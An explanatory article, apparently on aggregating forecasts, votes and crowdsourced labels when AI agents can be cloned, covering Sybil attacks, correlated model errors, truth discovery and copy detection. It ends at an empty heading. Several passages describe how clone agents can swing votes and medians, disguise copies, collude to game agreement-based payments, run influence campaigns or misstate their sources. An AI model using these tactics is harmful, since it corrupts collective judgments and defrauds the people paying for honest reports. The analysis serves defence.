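# Aggregating forecasts, votes and ratings when AI agents can be cloned

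## Why the number of agents is not the number of opinions

Many institutions combine separate judgments into one. Forecasting sites take the average or median of their users' probabilities, elections count ballots, and online shops average star ratings. Companies that prepare data for machine learning pay several people to label the same photograph and keep the majority's label. A rule for combining judgments is called an aggregator. Each of these aggregators starts from a count of reports, and for a long time that count was a fair guide to how many people had considered the question, because every report took somebody time.

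AI agents weaken the link between the number of participants and the number of opinions. An agent is a language model combined with software that lets it open accounts, browse, post, vote, and keep working for days. One person or firm, the operator, can run thousands of agents on the same model. These agents are clones of one another, and a thousand of them may add no more knowledge than one.

### Why pooling works

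An average beats its typical contributor because errors cancel. Suppose 25 forecasters each miss by about 10 percentage points, some too high and some too low, and one forecaster's miss is no guide to another's. The error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasters, so it comes to about 2 points. For votes the matching result is Condorcet's jury theorem, which the French mathematician published in 1785. If every voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and the voters err independently, then the majority is right more often than any single voter, and it comes as close to certainty as one likes when the group grows. With voters who are right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. (Below one half the theorem runs backwards, and bigger groups do worse.)

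The result depends entirely on independence. Suppose the 101 voters think for themselves on half of the questions, and on the other half they all repeat one newspaper, which is right 60% of the time. The majority is then right about 79% of the time, and adding ten thousand more voters of the same sort cannot raise that above 80%. Averaging has a similar limit. If the errors of each pair of the 25 forecasters correlate at 0.2, their average misses by nearly 5 points instead of 2, and adding more such forecasters cannot bring the error much below 4.5. Statisticians describe this loss with the effective number of reports, which is the number of independent reports that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. For these 25 forecasters, it is about four.

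Clones are the extreme case, because they all share one opinion. If 100 honest voters split 60 to 40, an operator can reverse the result by adding 21 clones to the losing side, which then wins 61 to 60 with clones casting 17% of the ballots. The operator needs one more clone than the winning margin, so close contests take few clones to overturn, while a 90 to 10 split would take 81.

If 20 honest forecasters put the chance of an event at 0.3 and 21 clones say 0.9, the average of the 41 forecasts is 0.61. The median, the middle number when all the forecasts are put in order, is 0.9, the same as if only the clones had taken part. The median is the usual protection against extreme forecasts, but it only works while the bad forecasts are a minority. With 19 clones, it would have stayed at 0.3 whatever number they submitted. An operator who can add accounts at will can make the clones the majority.

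Clones can also affect the result indirectly. If participants can see each other's reports, clones can lead honest participants to change theirs before the reports are combined. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, cite an experiment with a group of debating AI agents. A single persuasive adversary, with no apparent supporters, cut the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

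### The Sybil attack

Computer scientists faced this problem long before language models. In a peer-to-peer network, users' own machines divide storage and other work among themselves. Many such networks guard against faulty machines by giving the same job to several and relying on most of them to work correctly. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur of Microsoft Research pointed out that this defense fails if one faulty participant can present many identities, because that participant may then control a large share of the system. The name comes from a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder. More generally, a Sybil attack is one operator posing as many participants to gain influence or money.

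Douceur's main result is that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority that vouches for identities, except under "extreme and unrealistic" assumptions about resources and coordination.

A computer can judge a stranger on a network only by the messages it receives. It can set the stranger a task that uses up something scarce, such as computation or storage, and reject anyone who fails. But the task has to be light enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with a hundred times that participant's resources can pass it a hundred times. The test limits everyone to one identity only if all participants have about equal resources and take it at the same moment. If they take it at different times, an attacker can pass once, free the machine, and pass again under a new name. Asking accepted participants to vouch for newcomers doesn't prevent this either, because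 the attacker's accepted identities can vouch for the next batch. The remaining option is a body that verifies participants' identities.

Later researchers have mostly accepted this and looked for cases where the premises can be relaxed. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) reviews several attempts. SybilGuard and SybilRank, two defences for social networks, use the connections between accounts. They assume that honest accounts are well connected to each other and have few links to fake ones, and they spread trust outwards from accounts already known to be honest. Schoenebeck and colleagues showed that attacks at the edges of the network defeat a whole class of these methods. (Agents that can befriend real users would make the "few links" assumption less reliable, though this is an inference, not a measurement.) Cheng and Friedman proved that no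 symmetric reputation function, roughly one that treats all accounts alike and has no trusted starting point, can resist Sybil attacks, while some asymmetric ones can. Friedman and Resnick showed that if anyone can come back under a new name, people have to distrust all newcomers, including the honest ones.

In practice, a lot depends on how many resources an attacker actually needs to add one more identity. *Identity Amortization* (2026) studies this for systems that demand some resource for each identity they admit.

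### What AI changes

Douceur's paper opens with a line from Judith Donath, that one can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". Time and energy were the real limit because accounts were fairly easy to register but took work to keep convincing. Each needed a history, a distinct manner, opinions on more than one subject, and replies that fit the conversation. Earlier influence campaigns used simple bots that repeated slogans, or paid people in offices, and *IO Factory* (2026) describes these operations as expensive, slow and hard to scale. Agents can now maintain ordinary-looking identities over long periods. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), an agent's capabilities can be duplicated at almost no extra cost, and no current standard guarantees that two agents are separate entities. Proof of personhood, which is meant to give each human exactly one account,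 does not work for agents because they have no body to check.

The price of making each account active and different from the next has collapsed, but phone numbers, network addresses and computing power still cost money, and platforms still remove accounts.

Moltbook, an internet forum launched in January 2026, lets AI agents post, comment, vote and collect a reputation score called karma. Within days, the security firm Wiz found its database open to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. Nothing limited the rate of registration, so a short script could have added millions more, and the site had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI. Gal Nagli of Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). One record that Wiz printed shows an agent with a karma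 score of 502,223 and 18 followers. The record alone does not prove that anyone inflated the score, but it is hard to read the score as a measure of how highly others regarded the agent.

Reid and colleagues treat the Moltbook figures as some evidence of fabricated identities, but that evidence is limited. The average of 88 agents per owner doesn't show how the agents were distributed. The site also invited people to run many agents, and many of these may never have posted. However, there may be fewer than 17,000 people behind the agents, because that figure counts owner accounts and one person may hold several. In June 2026, the site's own counter showed about 2.9 million registered agents, with roughly 207,000 listed as verified by a human. Either set of figures is reason enough not to read a Moltbook vote as the opinions of a million people.

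The other case, unlike Moltbook, concerns platforms for people. On 18 September 2026 the New York Times published an investigation by Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026), *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*. US officials and security researchers told the reporters that groups in Iran, China and Israel had built hundreds of agents on freely available Chinese models and used them to run networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. The agents handled every stage, from creating the accounts to coordinating the messages. A fuller reprint, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), adds that nearly 80,000 people followed the Iranian accounts, which posed as ordinary Americans in big cities.

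The officials spoke anonymously, and even they described the campaigns as crude. One firm in the story, IntelEye of Tel Aviv, disputes its role. According to the Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, the firm's co-founder says that the work was defensive research, that only about 1,000 of the 10,000 accounts it bought worked, and that the agents' comments did little to boost engagement. Those numbers, if they are right, suggest that identities on the big platforms are still some way from free.

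Less than three weeks later, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) gave a more cautious assessment. It found "no clear evidence" that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale, and Schroeder and colleagues expect mixed teams of people and AI to come first. Their assessment is a judgment within a risk analysis, not a measurement, and it need not contradict the Times. They use "swarm" only for coordinated, persistent and adaptive systems of many agents, as distinct from centrally managed networks of invented personas. A crude campaign of some hundreds of agents may well not meet that definition.

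The distinction matters less for an aggregator than for propaganda. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats whether AI-run campaigns change public opinion as an open question. But the 21 clones in the vote above only had to be counted. They persuaded nobody, and a human with a spreadsheet could have directed them all.

### Four kinds of clones, three questions

Clones differ in what they submit and why, and a defence that stops one kind can be useless against another, as the forecasting example shows.

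Exact copies submit identical reports, such as 0.9 from all 21 accounts, and a simple search for duplicates finds them. Disguised copies hold the same information but vary their numbers, timing and wording. One might report 0.86 in the morning and another 0.94 after lunch, with reasoning written in a different style. The median drops only to 0.86, the lowest of the clones' numbers, so the operator loses very little influence by disguising them. Language models produce such variations well and easily, so searching for duplicates has become much less useful.

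Coordinated copies follow a shared plan, which may have nothing to do with what the question asks. For instance, clones might answer "yes" whenever the question has an even number of letters. When nobody knows the true answer, some schemes pay participants for agreeing with each other. Clones that secretly share such a rule can agree perfectly and collect the payment without trying to answer the question.

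Honest copies are the awkward case because nobody is cheating. Suppose 21 people each ask their own assistant for a forecast. The assistants all run on the same model, find the same news article and sincerely report 0.9. They may have 21 different operators, so "clone" is a loose term for them, but their errors still coincide. Reid and colleagues note that when many agents come from one specification, a single flaw repeats across all of them, in a way that has no parallel among human employees. Banning such agents would be unfair and would throw away information. Together they should get roughly the weight of one report, but an aggregator that counts accounts gives them the weight of 21.

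For any scheme that pools reports, we can ask whether clones can gain influence over the result, whether they can gain money, and whether anyone can tell them from independent participants. Researchers call a mechanism sybilproof if splitting into several identities brings no gain, but the term means little unless they specify which gain. Suppose a forecasting contest pays each account in proportion to the money it puts at risk. An operator who divides 100 dollars among 100 accounts earns the same as with one account, so the payments are sybilproof. But if the organisers then publish the plain median over accounts, the operator is counted 100 times instead of once. Clones can also gain money without gaining influence. If a firm pays a dollar per label, 21 copies of a correct label earn 21 dollars but don't change the majority answer.

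Clones are hard to identify from their reports. In the example, the twenty honest forecasters all said 0.3, so they look more like copies than the disguised clones do. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) makes the general point that identical reports can come from independent observations, while very different reports can be reworkings of a single observation, and no rule that uses only the reports can always tell these cases apart. Berriaud and Wattenhofer, whose work the paper discusses, have designed aggregators that give near-duplicates no extra influence. Such a rule would stop the exact copies, but it would discount the twenty honest forecasters just as heavily. To do better, the organisers need information beyond the reports, such as who runs each account, what each agent read, or the true answer to at least some of the questions.

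## Thirty-two agents reading one document

Three analysts predict that a company will default on its debts. One has read its audited accounts, another has payment data from its banks, and the third has interviewed its main suppliers. Three other analysts make the same prediction in long, quite different notes, but all three started from the same credit-rating report. Each group casts three votes for default, but only the first group has three pieces of evidence.

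In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Marc Bara of the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya uses this contrast to work out when one more report should change what people believe. This depends on evidence roots, the original observations or documents that reports are based on.

### A report that adds nothing

Let Θ (theta) be the unknown fact, such as whether the company will default. Let R be the reports already in hand and Z a new one. Bara calls Z an epistemic Sybil when

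I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much, on average, Z reduces uncertainty about Θ for someone who already knows R. If it is zero, reading Z should not change the beliefs about Θ of a person who has drawn the right conclusions from R.

The definition doesn't refer to accounts, wording or motives. A faithful translation of an earlier report adds no evidence, and neither does an honest summary by a different person. But an operator who posts new bank records from a second account has added evidence, even though the second participant is fake. The value of a report also depends on what came before it, so people may learn nothing from a tenth report that would have been very informative as the first.

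If every agent's report derives only from a document E, all the reports together contain at most as much information about Θ as E does. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. A second report can still add information to the first, because agents read imperfectly and a second reading may catch something the first one missed.

### Two matching reports

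Clones would not be a problem for an aggregator that could calculate I(Θ; Z | R), but Bara proves that this quantity cannot be calculated from the reports alone.

Two agents answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely at the outset. Each agent is correct with probability p = 0.7, and both answer yes. If the second agent copied the first, its answer adds no information, and the probability of yes stays at the 0.70 it reached after the first report.

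If the agents err independently, they can both answer yes in two ways. Either yes is true and both are right, which has a weight of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, or no is true and both are wrong, which has a weight of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The probability that yes is true is therefore 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.845. If each agent is right with probability p, the formula is p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

An aggregator that takes only the reports as input receives "yes, yes" in both situations, so it has to return the same number in both. The two correct numbers are 0.145 apart, so any number it returns is off by at least half that, 0.072, in one of the situations. Choosing the number at random doesn't help, because the expected errors in the two situations still add up to at least 0.145. These limits hold even though the aggregator knows exactly how accurate each agent is.

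The unavoidable error grows with the number of reports. Five matching yes reports justify a probability of 0.70 if four are copies of the fifth, and about 0.986 if all five are independent. An aggregator that can't tell which is true will be off by at least 0.14 in one of the two cases.

The theorem describes the worse of two cases on a single question, but organisers may have more information. If they know that half of all pairs are copies, they can answer 0.75 to every matching pair and be right on average, though that answer is wrong for both copied and independent pairs. An operator who learns of this policy can send more copies and make it wrong on average too. A long history of answers also helps organisers identify copies, because independent agents of this accuracy agree on only 58% of questions, while exact copies agree on all of them. However, an operator can make the copies disagree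 now and then.

### How much one source can give

Most cases fall between a pure copy and an independent report. Several agents read the same document, and each makes some of its own mistakes. Bara models this with two layers of error. The document gives a figure E that differs from the truth Θ by an error with variance σ² (the average squared error). Each agent's report differs from E by a reading error with variance ν².

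Now average m reports. If the reading errors are independent, they tend to cancel. The document's error does not, because every report contains it. The error variance of the average is

σ² + ν²/m

compared with σ² + ν² for one report. Let ρ (rho) be σ² / (σ² + ν²), the share of a single report's error variance that comes from the document. It is also the correlation between the errors of any two reports. Dividing the variance of one report by the variance of the average gives the effective number of reports:

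m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

The effective number is m when ρ = 0 and 1 when ρ = 1. As m grows, it approaches a limit of 1/ρ, because the average can be no better than a perfect reading of the document. If each agent had a separate document, the error variance would be (σ² + ν²)/m, which falls towards zero as m grows.

Leslie Kish used this formula for survey samples in 1965, and *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) traces its use for correlated votes to work by Boland in 1989 and Ladha in 1992. For votes, the formula describes how much the vote count varies but does not directly give the chance that the majority is right.

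So far we have assumed that the agents' reading errors are independent, which is doubtful for agents running on the same model, because they may all misread the same line. If the correlation between two agents' reading errors is γ (gamma), the shared part of those errors no longer cancels, and the total correlation between two reports rises to (σ² + γν²) / (σ² + ν²).

For the agents that Bara tested, σ² was about 2,519 and ν² about 5,108, which makes ρ equal to 0.33. If their reading errors were independent, 32 reports would count as 32 / (1 + 0.33 × 31), or about 2.9, and even a million would count as only about 3. But the reading errors had a correlation of 0.719, which raises the total correlation to 0.81 and reduces the value of the 32 reports to about 1.2.

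### The revenue memos

Those figures come from more than 20,000 calls to a small Haiku-class language model. Bara wrote memos about the quarterly revenue of invented companies. Each memo gives one business segment's revenue outright, a second as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over the previous quarter. The agent has to work out the unstated total. That total differs from the company's true revenue by a random amount, typically 50 for companies that average 500, so even an agent that read the memo perfectly would still be somewhat wrong.

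The companies were fictional because the model might have learned real companies' revenue in training. As a check, Bara asked for revenue estimates from the company name alone, and these were almost unrelated to the true figures.

Bara used 100 invented companies to estimate the variances and another 300 for the test. Each aggregator produced a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. For a naive aggregator, which treats all reports as independent, the intervals contained the true revenue 94.0% of the time with a single report, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 reports on the same memo. The extra reports barely improved the estimates but made the intervals much too narrow. The intervals implied a typical error of about 15, while the actual error was about 84.

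A better aggregator accounted for all the reports coming from one memo by applying the formula with ρ = 0.33. Its coverage stayed between 85% and 94%, which was still too low because the reading errors coincided. Averaging 32 reports cut the error variance by only 18%, whereas with independent reading errors it would have fallen by about two thirds. When Bara included the correlation of 0.719 in the formula, coverage returned to between 94.0% and 95.3% for every number of reports. Bara tried this correction only after the simpler version had failed, and labels it exploratory. However, the 0.719 came from the 100 companies outside the test, so the correction was not simply fitted to the test results.

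In a second experiment, the number of reports stayed at 16 and the number of memos varied. With one memo per company, the naive aggregator's coverage was 40.0%, against 86.0% for the aggregator that took account of sources. The gap closed as the number of memos rose, and with 16 memos, one for each report, both reached 92.7%. The typical error was then about 23, less than a third of the error with 32 readings of one memo.

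All 16 agents ran on the same model, yet treating them as independent worked well once they had different memos. The model repeated its mistakes when it reread a page but mostly made new ones on new pages. That pattern is plausible for arithmetic slips but less safe to assume for questions of judgement, where a model may have the same bias whatever it reads.

The experiments cover one small model and one kind of document, so 0.719 can't be assumed to hold elsewhere. The model's weak arithmetic caused much of the reading error, and today's stronger models would make few of these errors. Their individual reports would be better but also more redundant. As ν² shrinks towards zero, ρ rises towards one, and 32 reports carry barely more information than one. Bara tried a larger model but could not use it because it had no explicit setting for the randomness of its answers, and so could not supply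 independent repeat readings.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Clones run by one operator are easy to distrust. Reports from 32 operators who don't know each other and use models from different companies would look independent, but researchers who have compared such models' mistakes find that the reports partly duplicate each other, even when no one intends to deceive.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did pairs of accurate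 models, even when they had different makers and designs. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Models with different brand names may therefore share an origin.

Two accurate models agree more often than two inaccurate ones simply because both are right more often. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) corrected for this with a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. The measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each only with models of similar ability from other developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

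*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) describes the same problem using the effective number. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar models could count as more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would be wrong in about one unanimous case in 5,000.

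Using different model families barely helped, since errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. Rewording the prompt or making the answers more random changed almost nothing, so giving each agent a different prompt does not make their judgments independent. People share errors too. Kohli estimates that panels of ten human annotators are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, although this treats the annotators as interchangeable.

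Some questions are hard for everyone, which could explain why the panels' errors are correlated. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, and found that it explained at most about a third of the accuracy the panels lost through correlated errors. Correlated errors harm the aggregate equally, whatever their cause.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models on choosing the better of two responses. Their panels included GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies, along with Gemini models and small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The table gives their results on 400 pairs of responses.

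| Panel | Models | Average error correlation | Effective number | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| The same three plus three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| All eleven | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The effective number measures redundancy, not quality. The three strongest models have an effective number of only 1.4, but their majority vote beats that of all eleven models, which have an effective number of 3.8. On another 300 pairs, where the strong models had less of an advantage, the panel of eleven did better, 71% to 68%. Weak but different models seem to help when the strong ones are not much better.

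The average correlation can also understate how often a whole panel fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on the same mathematics problems. On 5.2% of the problems, every model failed, which is more than twice the rate Chen could predict from the correlations between pairs of models. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, so the exact factor is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that a panel rated as "effectively three judges" can fail without three separate things going wrong.

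Lower correlation may also do less good than it appears to. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors correlate at ρ, the answer is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 30% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 9% of the time. An error correlation of 0.36 raises that rate to 16.6%, and reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers it only to 14.5%. Gorbett and colleagues found the same drop in correlation, from 0.36 to 0.26, when they paired models from different families instead of the same family, using classifiers that read a verdict from each model's internal activity. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With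 another type of classifier, it rose slightly. Choosing more accurate models would have reduced this overlap more than choosing models from different families.

Forecasts show even higher correlations, but these are harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The formula counts the three models as 1.2 independent forecasters. But Spiro measured the models' errors against the same yes-or-no outcomes, which by itself raises the correlation. Two forecasters who answer 50% to everything have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. The models are also old now. Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters on Metaculus had moved towards the models' views after ChatGPT appeared. There were none beyond a common movement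 towards the truth, though the sample was too small to detect a modest effect.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that panels of different models can still be more accurate than repeated samples from a single model of the same accuracy, because one model repeats its own errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared how 38 models compose their answers by testing how well pairs of texts compress together. Five-model panels chosen for variety on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable panels.

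A simple majority vote often misses correct answers that some of the panel gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. Their majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Better weights can recover part of the loss if organisers have past questions with known answers. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, fitted weights for 15 models on resolved prediction-market questions and tested them on later ones. Models with unusual errors tended to get large weights, while a model's accuracy had little effect on its weight. Weighting reduced the average squared error from 0.313 for a plain average to 0.241, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 scored by answering 50% every time. Kohli had less success.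 The stable methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors, even when the correct answers were available for setting the weights.

### What a record of sources can certify

Organisers can't identify the sources behind reports from the reports alone, so they might ask for a record of the documents, data and earlier reports each agent used. Bara confirmed in a separate test that similarity of wording is not a substitute for this record.

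A trustworthy record can show that a new report derives only from reports already in the pool. If the agent added nothing of its own that bears on the question, an aggregator can ignore the new report, however original it looks. A record can also show which reports drew on the same document. In the memo experiment, knowing this and the measured ρ accounts for most of the improvement over the naive aggregator. But the record does not contain ρ or γ, so someone has to estimate them from cases with known answers, as Bara did with the 100 extra companies.

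A record of which documents the agents read cannot prove that their reports are independent. Two datasets may sample the same population, and two newspaper articles may rely on the same unnamed official. The record also leaves out what the model learned in training. An agent told only to paraphrase a document may correct a figure from memory, which adds information that wasn't in the document, and agents that read entirely different documents may repeat an error that they all learned in training.

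The original document can be false even if the record is genuine. An operator can publish 16 invented memos on 16 websites and send one agent to each. The record would correctly show 16 root documents, all of them false, so the operator would have carried out a Sybil attack with fake documents instead of fake accounts.

A trustworthy record works equally well against exact and disguised copies of one source, because the grouping ignores wording and timing. To handle honest copies, the record would also have to list the base model, and the aggregator would need a measured correlation for that model. Coordinated copies can evade the record altogether if each agent reads a different document and then answers according to a secret rule, because their records then look like those of independent agents. The record limits the clones' influence but not what they earn from a fixed fee per report.

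All of this assumes that participants fill in the record truthfully, and they have good reason not to. With the correlations from the memo experiment, an operator's 16 reports count as about 1.2 if the operator admits that they share a memo, but as 16 if the operator claims that each had a separate memo. The false claim multiplies the operator's influence by about 13. Honest participants have a smaller incentive to hide shared sources, because those who admit to having read the same article as everyone else get less weight than those who don't. Schemes that pay participants for agreeing, as peer prediction does, add a financial reason to copy in secret.

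Organisers could keep the record themselves, for example by supplying the documents and logging which agent opens which, but agents can also read documents from elsewhere. Some participants also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A journalist may want to show that two reports come from different people without naming either. Bara suggests that participants could use cryptography to commit to a hidden list of sources and prove that two lists do not overlap. The proof would cover only the sources they chose to list, and Bara leaves open how to make them list everything.

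## Crowdsourced labels: finding and discounting copied workers

A company wants to train software to recognise dog breeds, so it posts 10,000 photographs on a crowdsourcing platform, a website where people do small tasks for pay. To guard against mistakes, it buys five labels for each photograph from five different accounts. At 5 cents per label, the total cost is $2,500. An operator who controls three of the five accounts on every photograph can look at each photograph once, submit the same label three times and collect $1,500. Those three labels are also a majority, so the operator decides the final label for every photograph.

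Companies that buy labels have methods for giving careful workers more weight than careless ones. The most common method can give copied workers even more influence than a plain majority vote does.

### How truth discovery works

Truth discovery methods estimate the right answers and the workers' reliability together, using only the answers that workers submit. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic version in 1979, for cases such as several doctors who record different things about the same patient. In simplified form, it has four steps:

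1. For each photograph, take the most common label as the provisional answer.
2. Estimate each worker's accuracy as the share of their labels that match the provisional answers.
3. Count the labels again, with more weight for workers whose estimated accuracy is higher.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

Dawid and Skene assigned a probability to each possible answer instead of choosing one provisionally. They also estimated how often each worker gives each label for each true category, so a worker who always swaps huskies and malamutes still provides useful information.

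If a worker has accuracy A and each question has n wrong options, a common choice of weight is

ln(nA / (1 − A))

With four breeds to choose from, n is 3. A worker who is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 2.48, and one who is right 40% of the time gets 0.69. A worker who guesses is right 25% of the time and gets a weight of zero.

The method works when people answer independently. Each photograph has one right label and several wrong ones, so careful workers agree with each other more often than careless workers do. Clones agree whether or not they are careful.

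Suppose Ann, Ben and three clones label ten photographs. Ann is wrong on photographs 1 and 5, and Ben is wrong on 2 and 6. The clones all submit the same labels, which are right on photographs 1 to 4 and wrong on the other six. Ann and the clones name different wrong breeds on photograph 5, as do Ben and the clones on photograph 6.

| Worker | True accuracy | Accuracy estimated from agreement |
|---|---|---|
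| Ann | 80% | 30% |
| Ben | 80% | 30% |
| Each clone | 40% | 100% |

The clones outvote Ann and Ben on every photograph, so the clones' labels become the provisional answers. Ann matches these answers only on photographs 2, 3 and 4, and Ben only on 1, 3 and 4, and each gets a weight of 0.25 in the next count. The formula would give infinite weight to a worker who matches every answer, as the clones do, so programs cap the accuracy it uses. With a cap of 99%, each clone gets a weight of 5.7, enough for one clone to outvote Ann and Ben together. The answers don't change, so the procedure stops with only four of the ten labels right.

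If the operator had used one account, the majority would have been right on eight photographs, and the other two would have had three-way splits. The extra copies therefore halved the number of correct labels. They also made the two best workers, Ann and Ben, look like the worst, so Ann and Ben could lose their pay.

*Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method* (2026) shows the same failure in four established truth-discovery methods. The methods had to identify the authors of books from conflicting listings, some from fake sources. With ten fake sources that each gave a different wrong answer, the methods were right on 53% to 58% of the books, the same as with one fake source. When all ten gave the same wrong answer, the methods were right on 1% to 23%.

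The company may not notice the problem. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2018) found in *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing* that popular truth-discovery methods greatly overestimate their own accuracy when the labels are poor. They designed a method with less of this bias, but their proof that its estimates approach the true values assumes that most workers report truthfully.

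### Test questions

Truth discovery failed in the example because it started from agreement among the workers. Weights based on the workers' true accuracies would have given Ann and Ben a combined weight of 5.0 and the three clones a combined weight of 2.1.

The company can estimate workers' true accuracy with test questions, also called golden questions. It has experts label some photographs, mixes these in with the rest, and drops or down-weights workers who get too many of them wrong.

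Suppose each worker answers ten test questions and must get at least seven right. About 5% of workers with a true accuracy of 40% would pass by luck, and 12% of workers with an accuracy of 80% would fail. An honest worker with one account gets one chance, but an operator who opens 1,000 accounts at 40% accuracy, each given a different random set of tests, would have about 50 that pass, all still only 40% accurate. More test questions would reduce this number, but the company pays for every test answer and learns nothing new about its photographs.

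The method also assumes that workers treat test questions like any others. An operator who can recognise the test questions can answer those carefully and copy answers to the rest.

### Copy detection from shared mistakes

Another approach is to look for copying in the answers themselves. Copying is more likely when two workers keep giving the same wrong answers than when they give the same right ones. Workers may agree on right answers simply because both are good, but there are usually several ways to be wrong.

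Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, turned this into a calculation for websites that copy from each other. Let ε be the share of independent answers that are wrong, n the number of wrong options, and c the share of a copier's answers that are copied. Two independent workers give the same wrong answer with probability ε²/n, if all wrong options are equally likely. If one copies from the other, the probability is

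cε + (1 − c)ε²/n

With an error rate of 20%, three equally likely wrong options and a copying rate of 80%, two workers give the same wrong answer 1.3% of the time if they work independently and 16.3% of the time if one copies the other. Each shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about 12. A shared right answer multiplies them by only 1.2, and a disagreement multiplies them by 0.2.

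In the dog example, any two clones share four right answers and six wrong ones, which raises the odds of copying by a factor of almost seven million. Ann and Ben share six right answers and disagree on four photographs, which lowers the odds by a factor of about 200.

Dong and colleagues then discount the copies rather than discard them, because a copier may do some of its own work. The first clone counts as one vote. The second counts as 0.2, the chance that it answered independently of the first, and the third counts as 0.04. The clones have 1.24 votes in total, so Ann and Ben, with two votes, now win on photographs 7 to 10, and eight of the ten labels are right.

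This calculation used the true answers, which the company doesn't have. Dong and colleagues instead start by estimating who copied while allowing for each shared answer to be right or wrong. They then discount the probable copies, choose the answers, use those answers to estimate the copying again, and repeat. In their example, five sources list the employers of five researchers, and two of the sources copied a third. A plain vote gets two employers right. At first, the calculation gives an 87% probability of copying between two honest sources, because they agree on three researchers. After one round, those shared answers appear to be correct and the probability falls to 18%. The method then gets four employers right, and all five once it also weights sources by estimated accuracy. Dong and colleagues also report significant improvements on real and simulated data.

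*Incentivizing the Workers for Truth Discovery in Crowdsourcing with Copiers* (2019) applies the same idea to paid workers. It estimates copying and accuracy together and adds an auction in which workers bid for the job.

The calculation assumes that independent workers are more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. It also needs a reasonable number of wrong options, because two independent workers who are both wrong on a yes-or-no question always agree, which makes a shared mistake much weaker evidence of copying. The book test gives another reason for caution. ACCU, a method from Dong and colleagues' paper, was one of the four that failed, and it was right on only 6% of the books. The result does not show whether copy detection missed the ten fake sources or the tested version left out copy detection.

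Agents that give the same answers without colluding are harder to handle. Kim and colleagues found that language models often share wrong answers, so copy detection would flag many agents whose operators had never heard of each other. The aggregator should give those agents' labels less weight without cutting their pay.

Dong and colleagues describe an extension for questions where some wrong answers are more popular than others. It counts a popular shared mistake as weaker evidence of copying, which protects people who fall for the same trick question. But if many agents ran on one model, the model's typical mistakes would become popular, and the agents would keep more of their weight.

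### Clustering accounts

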